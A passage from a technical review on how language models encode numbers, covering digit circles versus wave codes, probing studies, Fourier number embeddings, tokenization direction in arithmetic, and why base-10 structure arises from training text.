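| 376 | 273.6° | 257.4° | 7.15 | 12.6° |
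| 377 | 277.2° | 261.0° | 7.25 | 9.0° |
| 378 | 280.8° | 264.6° | 7.35 | 5.4° |
| 379 | 284.4° | 268.2° | 7.45 | 1.8° |

All ten round to 7. The same holds for the hundreds digit and a wave of period 1,000, though the smallest margin shrinks to 0.18°. A model that stored only noiseless waves for the whole value would therefore pass the digit probe.

A digit circle can also imitate a code for the whole number. A tens circle that moves in ten steps is a sum of waves, and the wave of period 100 accounts for about 97% of its variance. Most of the rest comes from much weaker waves with periods near 11.1 and 9.1. Replacing the period-100 wave in the helix with a true tens circle would therefore change the fit very little. The sine probes can't distinguish the two either, because they can combine many waves to reproduce the steps.

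Moving a number halfway around the circle does not distinguish a digit code from a wave code. Half a turn shifts the tens digit by 5 under a digit code and the value by 50 under a wave code, so 375 becomes 325 under both.

The codes behave differently in addition. In 375 + 48 = 423, the tens digits 7 and 4 are at 252° and 144° on the digit circle. Their angles add up to 396°, which is the same as 36°, the position of 1. The correct digit is 2 because the units carry a 1. On the wave of period 100, 375 and 48 are at 270° and 172.8°. These angles add up to 442.8°, or 82.8° after a full turn, which is the position of 23, the last two digits of the answer. This result includes the carry because each angle on the wave depends on the units digit as well as the tens digit.

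### Tests that could separate the codes

The right-hand column of the table suggests a way to tell the two codes apart. Real hidden states are noisy, and under a wave code a small disturbance is enough to change the tens digit read from 370 or 379, while 374 and 375 are much less vulnerable. Misread tens digits should therefore cluster in numbers that end in 0 or 9. The direction of the error should also depend on the units digit, with 370 read as 360 and 379 read as 389. Under a digit code, the units digit should make no difference to errors in the tens digit.

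Levy and Geva's Llama probes read about 98% of individual digits correctly. If the noise in the angle follows a bell curve, a wave code would need noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4° to reach 98% on the tens digit, and nearly all of its errors would be in numbers ending in 0 or 9. A digit code could reach the same accuracy with noise of 7.7°, and only about a fifth of its errors would be in those numbers. A list of the misread numbers would show this difference, but accuracy scores alone do not. At 98% accuracy, 200 test numbers yield only about four tens errors per layer, so the test would need more numbers or combined results from several layers.

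A circular probe for *n* mod 100 could also distinguish digit circles from a wave code for the whole number. The probe tolerates errors of up to 1.8°, so it should read about 80% of numbers correctly from a wave code with 1.4° of noise. It should read about 10% correctly from digit circles alone, because a linear probe could find the right group of ten but not the position within it.

Levy and Geva did not test base 100, but they tested base 1000, where the lower digit is *n* mod 1000 and its circle is a wave of period 1,000. In Llama's best layer for base 10, the probe got the hundreds digit right at least 96% of the time. If the layer held a wave precise enough for that, the base-1000 probe should have got about 8% of numbers right, but it got 0% in every layer. This is only weak evidence against a wave, because the base-1000 probe must also distinguish a leading 0 from a leading 1, whose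 targets are only 0.36° apart, and it may have failed for that reason. Mistral's result favors a wave, because its best layer reached 14%, far more than the roughly 1% that digit circles alone would give.

### Why several waves need less precision than one

The failure of Levy and Geva's base-2000 probe, which had to tell apart numbers only 0.18° from each other on one circle, is weak evidence against a code for the whole value. Such a code can share the work among several waves. Suppose that a model stores 375 as waves of period 10, 100 and 1,000, and each is off by 10° or more:

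1. The first wave reads 170° instead of 180°. This corresponds to 4.7, so the number ends in 5.
2. The second reads 280° instead of 270°, which corresponds to 77.8. The nearest number ending in 5 is 75.
3. The third reads 147° instead of 135°, which corresponds to 408. The nearest number ending in 75 is 375.

At each step, the remaining candidates are 36° apart, so each wave can be off by almost 18° without changing the answer, compared with 0.09° for the single circle. (Numbers from 1,000 to 1,999 need one more wave, with a period of 2,000, to choose between two candidates on opposite sides of the circle.) This larger margin explains how the sine probes can identify exact integers even though one large circle fails.

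The procedure also differs from reading each digit separately. With 5° of noise in every wave, the procedure would almost never fail, while a probe that read the tens digit from the period-100 wave alone would misread about 11% of numbers because it would not use the units digit to correct for the drift.

### FoNE, a code designed to be both

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) designed *FoNE* (Fourier Number Embedding) to fit both descriptions. It replaces each number in the text with a single token and adds waves with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on to that token's embedding. Each decimal place takes up two entries in the embedding. They chose several periods because neighboring numbers become almost indistinguishable on one very large circle.

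The input to FoNE is a wave code, but its output is a digit code. To produce a number, the model fills two entries of its last hidden state for each place, and the decoder picks the nearest of ten points on a circle. In between, the network has to remove the drift:

| Place in 375 | Angle in the input | Target angle in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 180° | 180° |
| Tens | 270° | 252° |
| Hundreds | 135° | 108° |

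Zhou and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic and compared FoNE with three other schemes. One split numbers into subwords with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. Another, xVal, multiplies the embedding of a single number token by the number's value, which places all numbers along a line.

| Scheme | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
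| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Subword tokens | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

The multiplication problems in this table had answers of up to eight digits. FoNE also reached 100% on three-digit multiplication. For six-digit decimal addition, it needed 6,400 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, and the token-based schemes needed 64 times as many. Zhou and colleagues report that a FoNE model with 38 million parameters outperformed a Llama 3.2 1B model they had fine-tuned on the same tasks.

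Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of periods. Adding waves based on 2 and 5 to those based on 10 made almost no difference, but using only 5 or only 7 reduced accuracy to below 5% on every task. With 5 alone, the model can't tell a 2 from a 7. Zhou and colleagues also tried a plain digit code that stores 567 as the three values 5, 6 and 7. It peaked at 99.3% on decimal addition after 100 passes through the training data, while FoNE did better after six. They attribute the difference to normalization, which rescales the hidden state and makes 888 and 999 look nearly the same. Rescaling doesn't change an angle, so circles may have this advantage in ordinary language models too, whether they hold digits or waves.

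*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) notes that FoNE makes addition a simple operation on each wave, but judges FoNE unsuitable under the paper's own requirements for a number code. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses an encoder that keeps FoNE's powers of ten as periods and adds a logarithm for overall size and a marker for the sign. FoNE shows that a network can convert waves into digits, but its designers fixed both how numbers are encoded and how digits are read out, so its success is not evidence that language models trained on ordinary text do the same.

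### Strengthening the waves

If models rely on waves in their arithmetic, repairing a distorted wave should reduce their errors. Kadlčík and colleagues tried this on the 1B Llama 3 model. Their probe misread only four of the model's number embeddings, those of 0, 4, 977 and 999, so they adjusted these four until the probe read them correctly. On problems involving these numbers, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. The experiment is small, but it is fairly direct evidence that the wave pattern matters for arithmetic, because nothing else in the model changed.

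Štefánik and colleagues got larger gains by changing how the model represented the answer instead. When a model was about to get a multiplication or division wrong, they mixed its hidden state with an artificial one that their probe would decode as the correct result. Depending on the model and layer, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. They take this as evidence that accuracy depends on how closely the hidden state follows the sine pattern. But they had to supply the correct answer, so the experiment mainly shows that later layers can use an answer in this form. In a separate test, removing layers that pulled the hidden state away from the pattern improved multiplication or division in four of six cases.

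None of these gains is evidence for waves over digits, because the units circle is a sine wave and the tens circle is very nearly one. Any change that makes the waves more regular should also make the digit circles more regular.

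## How digits are recovered from multi-digit tokens and from several tokens

A model has to work out a number from its tokens before storing it as digits or waves. A tokenizer may keep the whole number as one token, split it into single digits, or split it into tokens of up to three digits. Depending on the tokenizer, the model has to learn which digits a token contains, which place each digit belongs to, or both.

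### One token for the whole number

Llama 3 receives 347 as a single token ID that does not show its digits. Training can build the digits into the token's embedding, or an early MLP can act as a lookup table that recognizes the embedding of 347 and adds the digits to the hidden state.

Fu and colleagues read the units digit from Llama 3's embedding without error, and Kadlčík and colleagues recovered the whole number from it with sine probes. It is less clear whether the tens and hundreds digits have their own circles in the embedding or whether the early layers have to extract them from waves. Levy and Geva's scores for the first layers do not settle this, because they combine one-token and two-token numbers.

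A small network can learn which digits its number tokens contain from training on arithmetic alone. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained four-layer models from scratch on three-digit sums. In one version, each operand was a single token, but the model had to write the answer one digit at a time, starting with the units. The five best models got 98.6% of held-out sums right. A model needs the units digits of both operands to write the units digit of an unfamiliar sum, so these models must have learned the units digits of the thousand or so number tokens.

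Large models can also connect a familiar number token with its separate digits. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split whole prompts into single characters, so that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct received 3, 4 and 7 instead of 347. It still scored 66.0% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, compared with 82.0% with its usual tokens. Part of this loss comes from splitting the words. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct always receives numbers as single digits, and its score also fell, from 87.3% to 78.8%.

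### One token for each digit

When a tokenizer splits 347 into 3, 4 and 7, each token identifies a digit but not its place value. Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the 3 is the same in 347 and 3475. Even at the 7, the number might continue, and only the next token, such as a space or a plus sign, shows that it has ended.

A model can handle this by counting backward from the current token and revising the places as it goes:

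1. At the 3, the number so far is 3, so the 3 is in the units place.
2. At the 4, the number so far is 34. The 4 is in the units place, and the digit one token back is in the tens place.
3. At the 7, the number so far is 347, and the digit two tokens back is in the hundreds place.

One attention head could attend one token back and copy that digit onto the tens circle, while another attends two tokens back and copies that digit onto the hundreds circle. The model would not need to work out each digit's final place in advance. The results from Mistral fit this outline, though they do not identify any such heads. Zhu and colleagues could read the number formed so far, such as 56 partway through 5678, and Levy and Geva could read every digit at the last token. The method should become harder as numbers grow, because the model has to distinguish a digit nine tokens back from one ten tokens back.

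### Groups of up to three digits

Llama 3 and GPT-4 split longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left. The model has to determine both the digits in each token and the token's place value. The table shows how the value of the token 456 changes with the length of the number.

| Number | Split from the left | Value of 456 when split from the left | Split from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
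| 1234567 | 123 · 456 · 7 | 4,560 | 1 · 234 · 567 |
| 12345678 | 123 · 456 · 78 | 45,600 | 12 · 345 · 678 |
| 123456789 | 123 · 456 · 789 | 456,000 | 123 · 456 · 789 |

When a number is split into tokens from the right, each three-digit token stands for its own value times a power of 1,000. The last digit of the token 456 can therefore be in the units, thousands or millions place, but never in the tens or hundreds place.

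*IGC* (2025) describes a calculator built into Llama 3.1 8B, which first has to extract the operands from the tokens. It is easy to predict which part of which token holds a given digit when counting from the left. Counting from the right is harder because the answer depends on the length of the number, which a single token does not show. The calculator therefore reads the digits from the left and then shifts them to their proper places.

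### How much of the number reaches the last token

Fu and colleagues tested numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens. They trained linear probes to read *n* mod T from the last token's hidden state in a middle layer. The table gives Cohen's kappa in percent.

| Model | mod 2 | mod 5 | mod 10 | mod 100 | mod 1000 | mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 | −1.2 |
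| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.7 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 92.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 92.1 | −0.5 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 2.7 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | −0.4 |

Fu and colleagues point out that the model has to carry information across tokens, because the last token does not determine *n*. The last token does often determine the remainder, however. Llama 3 splits 123456 into 123 and 456, and 456 alone gives the remainders mod 10, 100 and 1000. If the test numbers were spread evenly over the range, about 90% of them had six digits and 9% had five. A probe that used only the last token could then get about 99% right for mod 100 and 91% for mod 1000. Llama 3 8B's scores were similar, at 98.5%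 and 92.1%, so they are weak evidence that earlier digits reached the last token.

The results for GPT-2 are more convincing. It has single tokens for only 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999, so at least 18% of six-digit numbers end in three digits without a token of their own. In nearly all of these cases, the last token holds only one or two of the three digits. The smaller GPT-2 scored 98.1% for mod 1000, so the digits missing from the last token must usually have reached the last position. The same argument applies to Mamba 2.8B, which has 877 such tokens and scored 98.7%.

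Fu and colleagues add, without giving a figure, that the probes also work for mod 10,000. This is a better test for Llama 3, because 123456 mod 10,000 is 3456, and the 3 belongs to the earlier token. Levy and Geva's experiment also provides some evidence, because their probes' average of 0.91 is too high to come from one-token numbers alone. In a number such as 1337, information about the token 133 must therefore reach the token 7, though perhaps not as separate digits.

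The failure for mod 7 does not mean that digits are missing. This remainder depends on all six digits:

*n* mod 7 = (units + 3 × tens + 2 × hundreds + 6 × thousands + 4 × ten-thousands + 5 × hundred-thousands) mod 7

A linear probe can add up contributions from the digits, but it cannot reduce the total mod 7, so it would fail even if the hidden state encoded every digit perfectly. For mod 1000, it only has to identify the last three digits. Waves with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000 would produce the same successes and failures, so these results do not distinguish a digit code from a wave code.

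### Splitting numbers from the left or the right

Singh and Strouse studied the effect of direction on arithmetic in 2024, using OpenAI models from 2023. Their example is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

- From the left: 830 · 208 · 0 + 352 · 945 · 6 = 118 · 315 · 36
- From the right: 8 · 302 · 080 + 3 · 529 · 456 = 11 · 831 · 536

When numbers are split into tokens from the right, each token of the answer depends on the operand tokens in the same position, plus any carry. When they are split from the left, the 315 in the answer depends on one digit from the first token of each operand and two from the second.

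OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so Singh and Strouse forced a split from the right by writing the numbers with commas. They gave the models 90 sums of two seven- to nine-digit numbers, along with eight solved examples. The commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well, so the benefit did not depend on commas being familiar. Separators that kept the split from the left did not help, which rules out the extra tokens as the cause.

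In a larger set of problems, almost all of GPT-3.5's difficulty came from sums whose answer was longer than either operand, as in the example. With the split from the left, it got 8.25% of these right. When it gave a wrong answer of the right length, the first three digits were always correct and the fourth, which begins the second token, was always wrong. When the answer was as long as one of the operands, the direction of the split made little difference.

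GPT-3.5 could realign the digits when it could write them out. Asking it to repeat the problem with commas before answering restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, while asking it only to put commas in the answer helped much less. Later versions of GPT-3.5 had the same weakness. It was much smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume to be a smaller model.

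Zheng and colleagues later found a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They fed tokens to the model directly, so they could change the split without adding characters. On 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, splitting from the right raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%, with no extra training for the new split.

Some developers have since built right-to-left splitting into their tokenizers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse as the reason for splitting 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567. A tokenizer that splits this way has to find the end of a number before it can make the first cut. The developers' first pattern for doing this unexpectedly took minutes on some documents with very long strings of digits, so they replaced it with a three-stage procedure.

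### Single digits or groups of three

Single-digit tokens avoid the choice of direction, and they usually give better arithmetic when the training is otherwise the same. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* reports that in models trained on 30 million examples of each task, single digits consistently beat groups of up to three, though they used the most tokens. Dutulescu and colleagues cite earlier controlled experiments with the same result.

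The advantage may come more from the output than the input. A model that writes 578 as one token has to choose among a thousand possibilities, and during training it gets no credit for two correct digits out of three. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann separated the effects of input and output by training small models on all four combinations of input and output tokens. They also trained linear probes to predict the answer's digits at the "=", before the model had written anything. The accuracy figures are for the five best models of each type.

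| Operands | Answer | Sums correct | Answer digits readable at "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% | Units only |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% | Units only |
| Single digits | Whole number | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | All three, units less clearly |

The models wrote the units first, so those that split answers into single-digit tokens held only the digit they were about to write. Probes for the other digits stayed close to the 10% chance level. This pattern clearly depends on the output tokens. Accuracy depends on them less clearly, because the two mixed types did almost equally well, and single-digit operands raised accuracy by more than 13 points among models with whole-number answers. Training provides stronger evidence that the output tokens matter, since it was faster and more reliable when the answer consisted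 of single digits.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports a similar difference in large models. As Gemma and Mistral wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer, probes could read that digit well but the last one with less than 24% accuracy. In Llama 3, which writes the answer as one token, probes could read all three digits. Gemma and Mistral may not have computed the later digits yet, so a failure to find them doesn't show that these models lack digit representations.

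Differences in how models split numbers into tokens complicate comparisons between models. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann examined 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, and 83 compared models with different schemes without pointing this out.

### Whether hidden states reflect a number's length

Because a digit's place depends on the length of the number, a model should benefit from representing the length. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for a jump in the hidden states where numbers gain a digit. The test used the numbers 4 to 20 for the boundary at 10 and a selection from 70 to 130 for the boundary at 100. Cacioli placed each number in four ordinary sentences, averaged the hidden states, and compared the distances between numbers with two predictions:

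- Magnitude only: |log *x* − log *y*|
- Magnitude and length: the same value, plus 1 if *x* and *y* have different numbers of digits

The second prediction fitted the actual distances better in all six models, at both boundaries and in every layer of the main analysis. The table shows how much higher its average rank correlation with those distances was.

| Model | Tokens for 9 and 10 | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 |
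|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1 and 1 | 0.023 | 0.319 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 1 and 1 | 0.032 | 0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 0.162 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 and 3 | 0.060 | 0.268 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1 and 2 | 0.063 | 0.279 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 2 and 3 | 0.087 | 0.476 |

Llama 3 is the most informative case because 9, 10, 99 and 100 are each a single token. An extra token therefore cannot cause the jump, so the model must have learned something that separates the shorter numbers from the longer ones. Cacioli concludes that a change in token count strengthens the effect but is not necessary for it. The results at 10 fit this conclusion, but at 100 the Llama models show a larger gain than Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, whose token counts do change.

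There was no such gain at 15, and only a small one at 150 (0.012 to 0.042). These controls show that the jump doesn't occur everywhere, but not that length causes it. Going from 99 to 100 also changes all three digits, if 99 is treated as 099. Testing for a jump between 199 and 200 would help, because all three digits change there too but the length stays the same.

When Cacioli asked whether a number had one digit or two, Gemma's answer switched at exactly 10 and Qwen's at 11 or 12, but Llama, Mistral and Phi showed no clear boundary. Cacioli also pushed Llama's hidden state along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. This changed the model's confidence by 0.62 at layer 5 but only 0.02 at layer 16, compared with a usual confidence of about 8. The difference in length therefore has a modest influence on comparisons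 in the early layers and almost none in the later layers, even though the jump between one-digit and two-digit numbers is clearer there.

### Marking the place of each digit

Several proposals would spare the model from working out each digit's place. The simplest is to write numbers backward, so the units come first and each digit's place is known as soon as it appears. According to the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained from scratch on reversed numbers add almost perfectly, but the method covers only addition and requires reversing the answers afterward. The survey also describes Abacus embeddings, which add information about a digit's place to its token at every layer. Combined with a network that applies the same layers repeatedly, they let models trained on 20-digit arithmetic work with 100-digit numbers.

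Another method puts a number's digit count before the number, so the place value of the first digit is available as soon as the model reads it. This improved addition of numbers with up to three digits. Dutulescu and colleagues put a special token before each number, with an embedding computed from the number's value and digit count. Their models did better than ordinary ones on arithmetic with operands of up to seven digits. When writing an answer, however, the model has to estimate this embedding before it produces the first digit, so it needs some information about the result in advance.

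Chetverina (2026), in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, proposes marking each group of three digits with its size, so that 1234567 becomes 1m, 234k and 567. One version gives each marked group its own token, which adds at most 10,000 tokens to the vocabulary, including tokens for decimals. Another version keeps the ordinary number tokens and adds ten markers. In the first version, 234k would mean 234,000 whatever the length of the number. The model would still have to learn that 234k contains a 2, a 3 and a 4, and that 234k and 234m share the same digits. Chetverina has not yet tested the scheme on a model.

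## Why the structure follows base 10

Llama 3 and Mistral split numbers into tokens differently, yet probes find base-10 digits in both. Levy and Geva suggest that the base comes from the training data, because decimal digits are often useful to a model, and that storing digits protects a number from small errors during a computation. They tested neither idea. Fu and colleagues studied the origin of the structure by training their own models and changing one condition at a time. They mainly found that two properties that look the same have different causes. Number embeddings nearly always contain strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but a linear probe can read the units digit from them only under some training conditions.

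### Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10

To measure the waves, Fu and colleagues list the values of each embedding entry for the numbers 0 to 999 and split each list into waves of different periods. They then add up the strength of each wave over all the entries. A peak at period 10 means the wave with that period is much stronger than waves with slightly longer or shorter periods.

Every system in the study that had learned from text had peaks at 2, 5 and 10. These included large models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, networks without attention such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector. The peaks also appeared without a model, when the researchers replaced each number's embedding with that number's frequency in the training text.

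The peaks in the raw frequencies probably come from people's preference for round numbers. In *The compositional nature of number concepts*, Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025) counted the number words from 1 to 99 in books in six languages. Frequency fell roughly with the square of the number, but multiples of 10 were much more common than their size predicted. In English, divisibility by 5 had an extra effect about a third as large as that of 10, and the effects of 3 and 2 were smaller still. Divisibility by 7 had no effect.

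Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, found the same preference in 1.7 million numbers from the British National Corpus. One reason is that round numbers can approximate nearby ones. A speaker might say that 100 people attended a lecture when 99 did. Which numbers count as round depends on the counting system. For minutes, 15 and 30 are round because an hour has 60.

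A preference for multiples of 10 would be enough to produce all three peaks. It puts a bump in the frequencies every ten numbers, and regularly spaced bumps like these are a sum of waves with periods of 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and 10/5. These periods include 5 and 2, so the peaks at 5 and 2 do not require a separate preference for multiples of 5 or even numbers.

### Why a peak does not make digits readable

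Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe can't find *n* mod T if the embeddings have no power at period T or its fractions (T/2, T/3 and so on). But they also prove that any amount of such power can coexist with a probe that does barely better than guessing. Their proof uses an embedding with only one entry, which places each number on a line. For T = 10, the position is

position = A × (units digit) + B × (the number without its units digit)

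For 377, the second part is 37. Take A = 1 and compare a small B with a large one:

| Number | Position if B = 0.001 | Position if B = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 371 | 1.037 | 223 |
| 377 | 7.037 | 229 |
| 381 | 1.038 | 229 |
| 387 | 7.038 | 235 |

With the small B, all the numbers from 0 to 999 that end in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, and no other numbers do, so a linear probe can separate the ten final digits perfectly. With the large B, 377 and 381 land on the same point, while 371 and 381 are 6 apart. A linear probe can only cut the line into ten intervals, one for each digit, and every long interval contains all ten digits in nearly equal numbers, so the probe gets at most about 11% right.

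The power at period 10 and its fractions is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the average position of the numbers that share each units digit. Changing B moves all ten averages by the same amount, so the distances between them don't change. The probe also depends on how widely the numbers scatter around each average, which the power at period 10 does not measure.

Real embeddings have a thousand or more entries, so a probe can search for a direction in which the averages are far apart and the scatter is small. Two models can have identical peaks even if only one has such a direction. This weakens earlier arguments for digit structure based on the peaks alone.

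### What the training text contributes

For their main experiments, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They used the Llama 3 tokenizer, which gives each number from 0 to 999 its own token. They then trained linear probes on the embeddings and scored them with Cohen's kappa. For a probe that chooses among T remainders, the formula is

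kappa = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

The standard transformer scored 85.4% for the units digit, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%.

The researchers then retrained the same transformer after removing different kinds of information from the text:

- To keep numbers from influencing each other, they divided each sequence into segments with at most one, two or eight number tokens and blocked attention between segments.
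- To limit context, they cut the text into windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens.
- To break the link between numbers and their subject matter, they replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other texts, in the original order.
- To leave only the frequencies, they replaced every number with a random one, drawing common numbers more often.

| Training text | Kappa for the units digit (%) |
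|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| Up to eight numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Up to two numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| One number per segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Numbers replaced at random | About 0 |

The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 were nearly the same in every row, including the last, so number frequencies are enough to produce the peaks. They are not enough to produce readable digits, which also require numbers in meaningful contexts. The surrounding words and the other numbers both help, but neither alone comes close to 85.4%. The model still scored 45.0% when no number could interact with another, and 28.8% when the numbers kept their order but no longer matched the text.

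These runs do not show which contexts reveal the units digit. Ordinal endings are one possibility, because 21, 31 and 371 all take "st". They would be available even in a two-token window, but they only distinguish numbers ending in 1, 2 or 3. Lists, page ranges and prices may reveal the other units digits.

A theory of circular embeddings helps explain how contexts could have this effect. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies words such as the months, for which the chance of two words appearing together depends mainly on the time between them. It proves that word-embedding methods turn this regularity into waves. Because December is next to January, the slowest wave repeats once a year and places the months on a circle.

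The circle of months survived even when all the statistics on months appearing with other months were removed. Other words preserve the order. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August. Similarly, in the run with one number per segment, numbers that share a units digit may develop similar representations by appearing near the same words.

Karkada and colleagues' theory does not predict digit circles by itself. It treats the number line as a sequence with two ends, like historical years. If the chance of two numbers appearing together fell steadily with the distance between them, the embeddings would follow an open curve, and waves with shorter periods would be steadily weaker, with no peak at a period of 10. A circle for the units digit requires 13 to be used in text more like 23 than like 24 in some respect. Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and places,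 but not digits.

The scores for other remainders also follow base 10. In the standard transformer, kappa was 96.1% for *n* mod 2, 63.5% for *n* mod 5 and 34.9% for *n* mod 4, and it was close to chance for 3, 7 and 9. The score for 5 is low even though the units digit is easy to read. A probe for *n* mod 5 has to put 2 and 7 in the same class, and these lie on opposite sides of the digit circle.

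### Architecture and optimizer

The design of the network matters as much as the text. Fu and colleagues trained four designs on the same 10 billion tokens, three of them with two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent networks that carry information forward in a running state, as the older LSTM does.

| Network | Kappa with Muon (%) | Kappa with AdamW (%) |
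|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | Not tested | Near 0 |

The LSTM is a practical example of the theorem. Its period-10 waves were stronger than the transformer's, but even in the best direction, the digit averages were very close together compared with the scatter around them. On this measure, the LSTM was about a hundred times worse than the transformer. Its waves closely resembled those in the raw number frequencies, so it had apparently learned little about each number beyond how common it is.

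Cutting the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to the previous result instead of replacing it, raised kappa to 39% for the units digit and 85% for *n* mod 2. An LSTM can therefore avoid the failure, which seems to come partly from how information passes between layers.

In the transformer, the peaks and the readable digits both developed gradually during training. Fu and colleagues also trained two of the finished transformers further on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The standard one learned much faster than the one whose training text had random numbers. This is consistent with digit structure helping with arithmetic, but the second model also lacked everything else that text can teach about numbers.

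### Learning digits from addition alone

The structure could also come from sources other than ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same size from scratch only on sums, using two optimizers and two random seeds. The outcome depended on whether each number fit into a single token.

With operands of up to nine digits, most numbers took two or three tokens. Every run developed peaks at the expected periods, and probes recovered *n* mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. In one of these models, a circular probe predicted the units digit from the embeddings with 84% accuracy.

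With operands and answers up to 999, every number was a single token. Only about 500,000 such sums exist, and the models went through their training examples roughly a thousand times. The waves now differed from run to run, and probes for all the remainders performed near chance. The circular probe's accuracy was 11%.

These two tasks differ in more than their tokens, so a further test used six-digit addition for both conditions. Models that split the numbers into groups of three digits learned the structure, but models with a single token for most six-digit numbers did not.

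The reason lies in what a model has to compute for each token of the answer. Take 456,789 + 123,456 = 580,245, with each number split into two groups of three digits:

1. The last groups add up to 789 + 456 = 1,245. The last token of the answer is 245, and 1 carries over.
2. The first groups add up to 456 + 123 + 1 = 580, which is the first token of the answer.

If *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> are the groups in position *i*, the corresponding token of the answer is

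*c*<sub>i</sub> = (*a*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>i</sub> + carry) mod 1000

The last position has no incoming carry, so the model has to add two numbers and ignore any thousands. It must write 245 for both 789 + 456 and 200 + 45, although the totals differ by 1,000. Waves whose period divides 1,000, such as 2, 5, 10 or 100, make this easy because adding 1,000 moves them a whole number of turns and leaves their angle unchanged. Adding 1,000 does change the angle of a wave with period 3, by a third of a turn, and of one with period 7, by six sevenths of a turn.

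These models use the same table of embeddings to read tokens and to choose the next one. The pressure to get *c*<sub>i</sub> right therefore acts directly on the number embeddings. In the single-token task, no total exceeds 999, so nothing wraps around. The sums would look exactly the same if numbers wrapped around at 1,111 instead, and training has no reason to favor periods that divide 1,000. (The formula assumes that the groups line up from the right, which is not always the case when a tokenizer splits numbers from the left.)

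This derivation explains the choice of periods better than it explains why models represent digits separately, because waves with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the whole value would solve the same task. The probes in these runs and in the runs on ordinary text also tested only small remainders, and *n* mod 10 is just the units digit. How models acquire codes for the tens and hundreds digits is therefore still largely inferred.

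### Other bases

To see whether the periods depend on how numbers are written, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three bases.

| Base | Prime factors | Remainders that probes could read |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 5 | *n* mod 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3 × 5 | *n* mod 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | None |

The base-15 result is strong evidence that the usual periods come from decimal notation and not from anything built into transformers. The same kind of network learns *n* mod 3 when the notation makes it useful.

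Fu and colleagues explain the base-16 result by coprime factors, which are factors with no common divisor except 1. Since 2 and 5 are coprime, a base-10 digit's remainders when divided by 2 and 5 identify it. For example, 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A model can therefore split addition mod 10 into two smaller problems and combine the results. The same works for base 15, with factors of 3 and 5. But 16 has no such pair. If we use 2 and 8, the digits 3 and 11 have the same remainders, because both are odd and leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 8.

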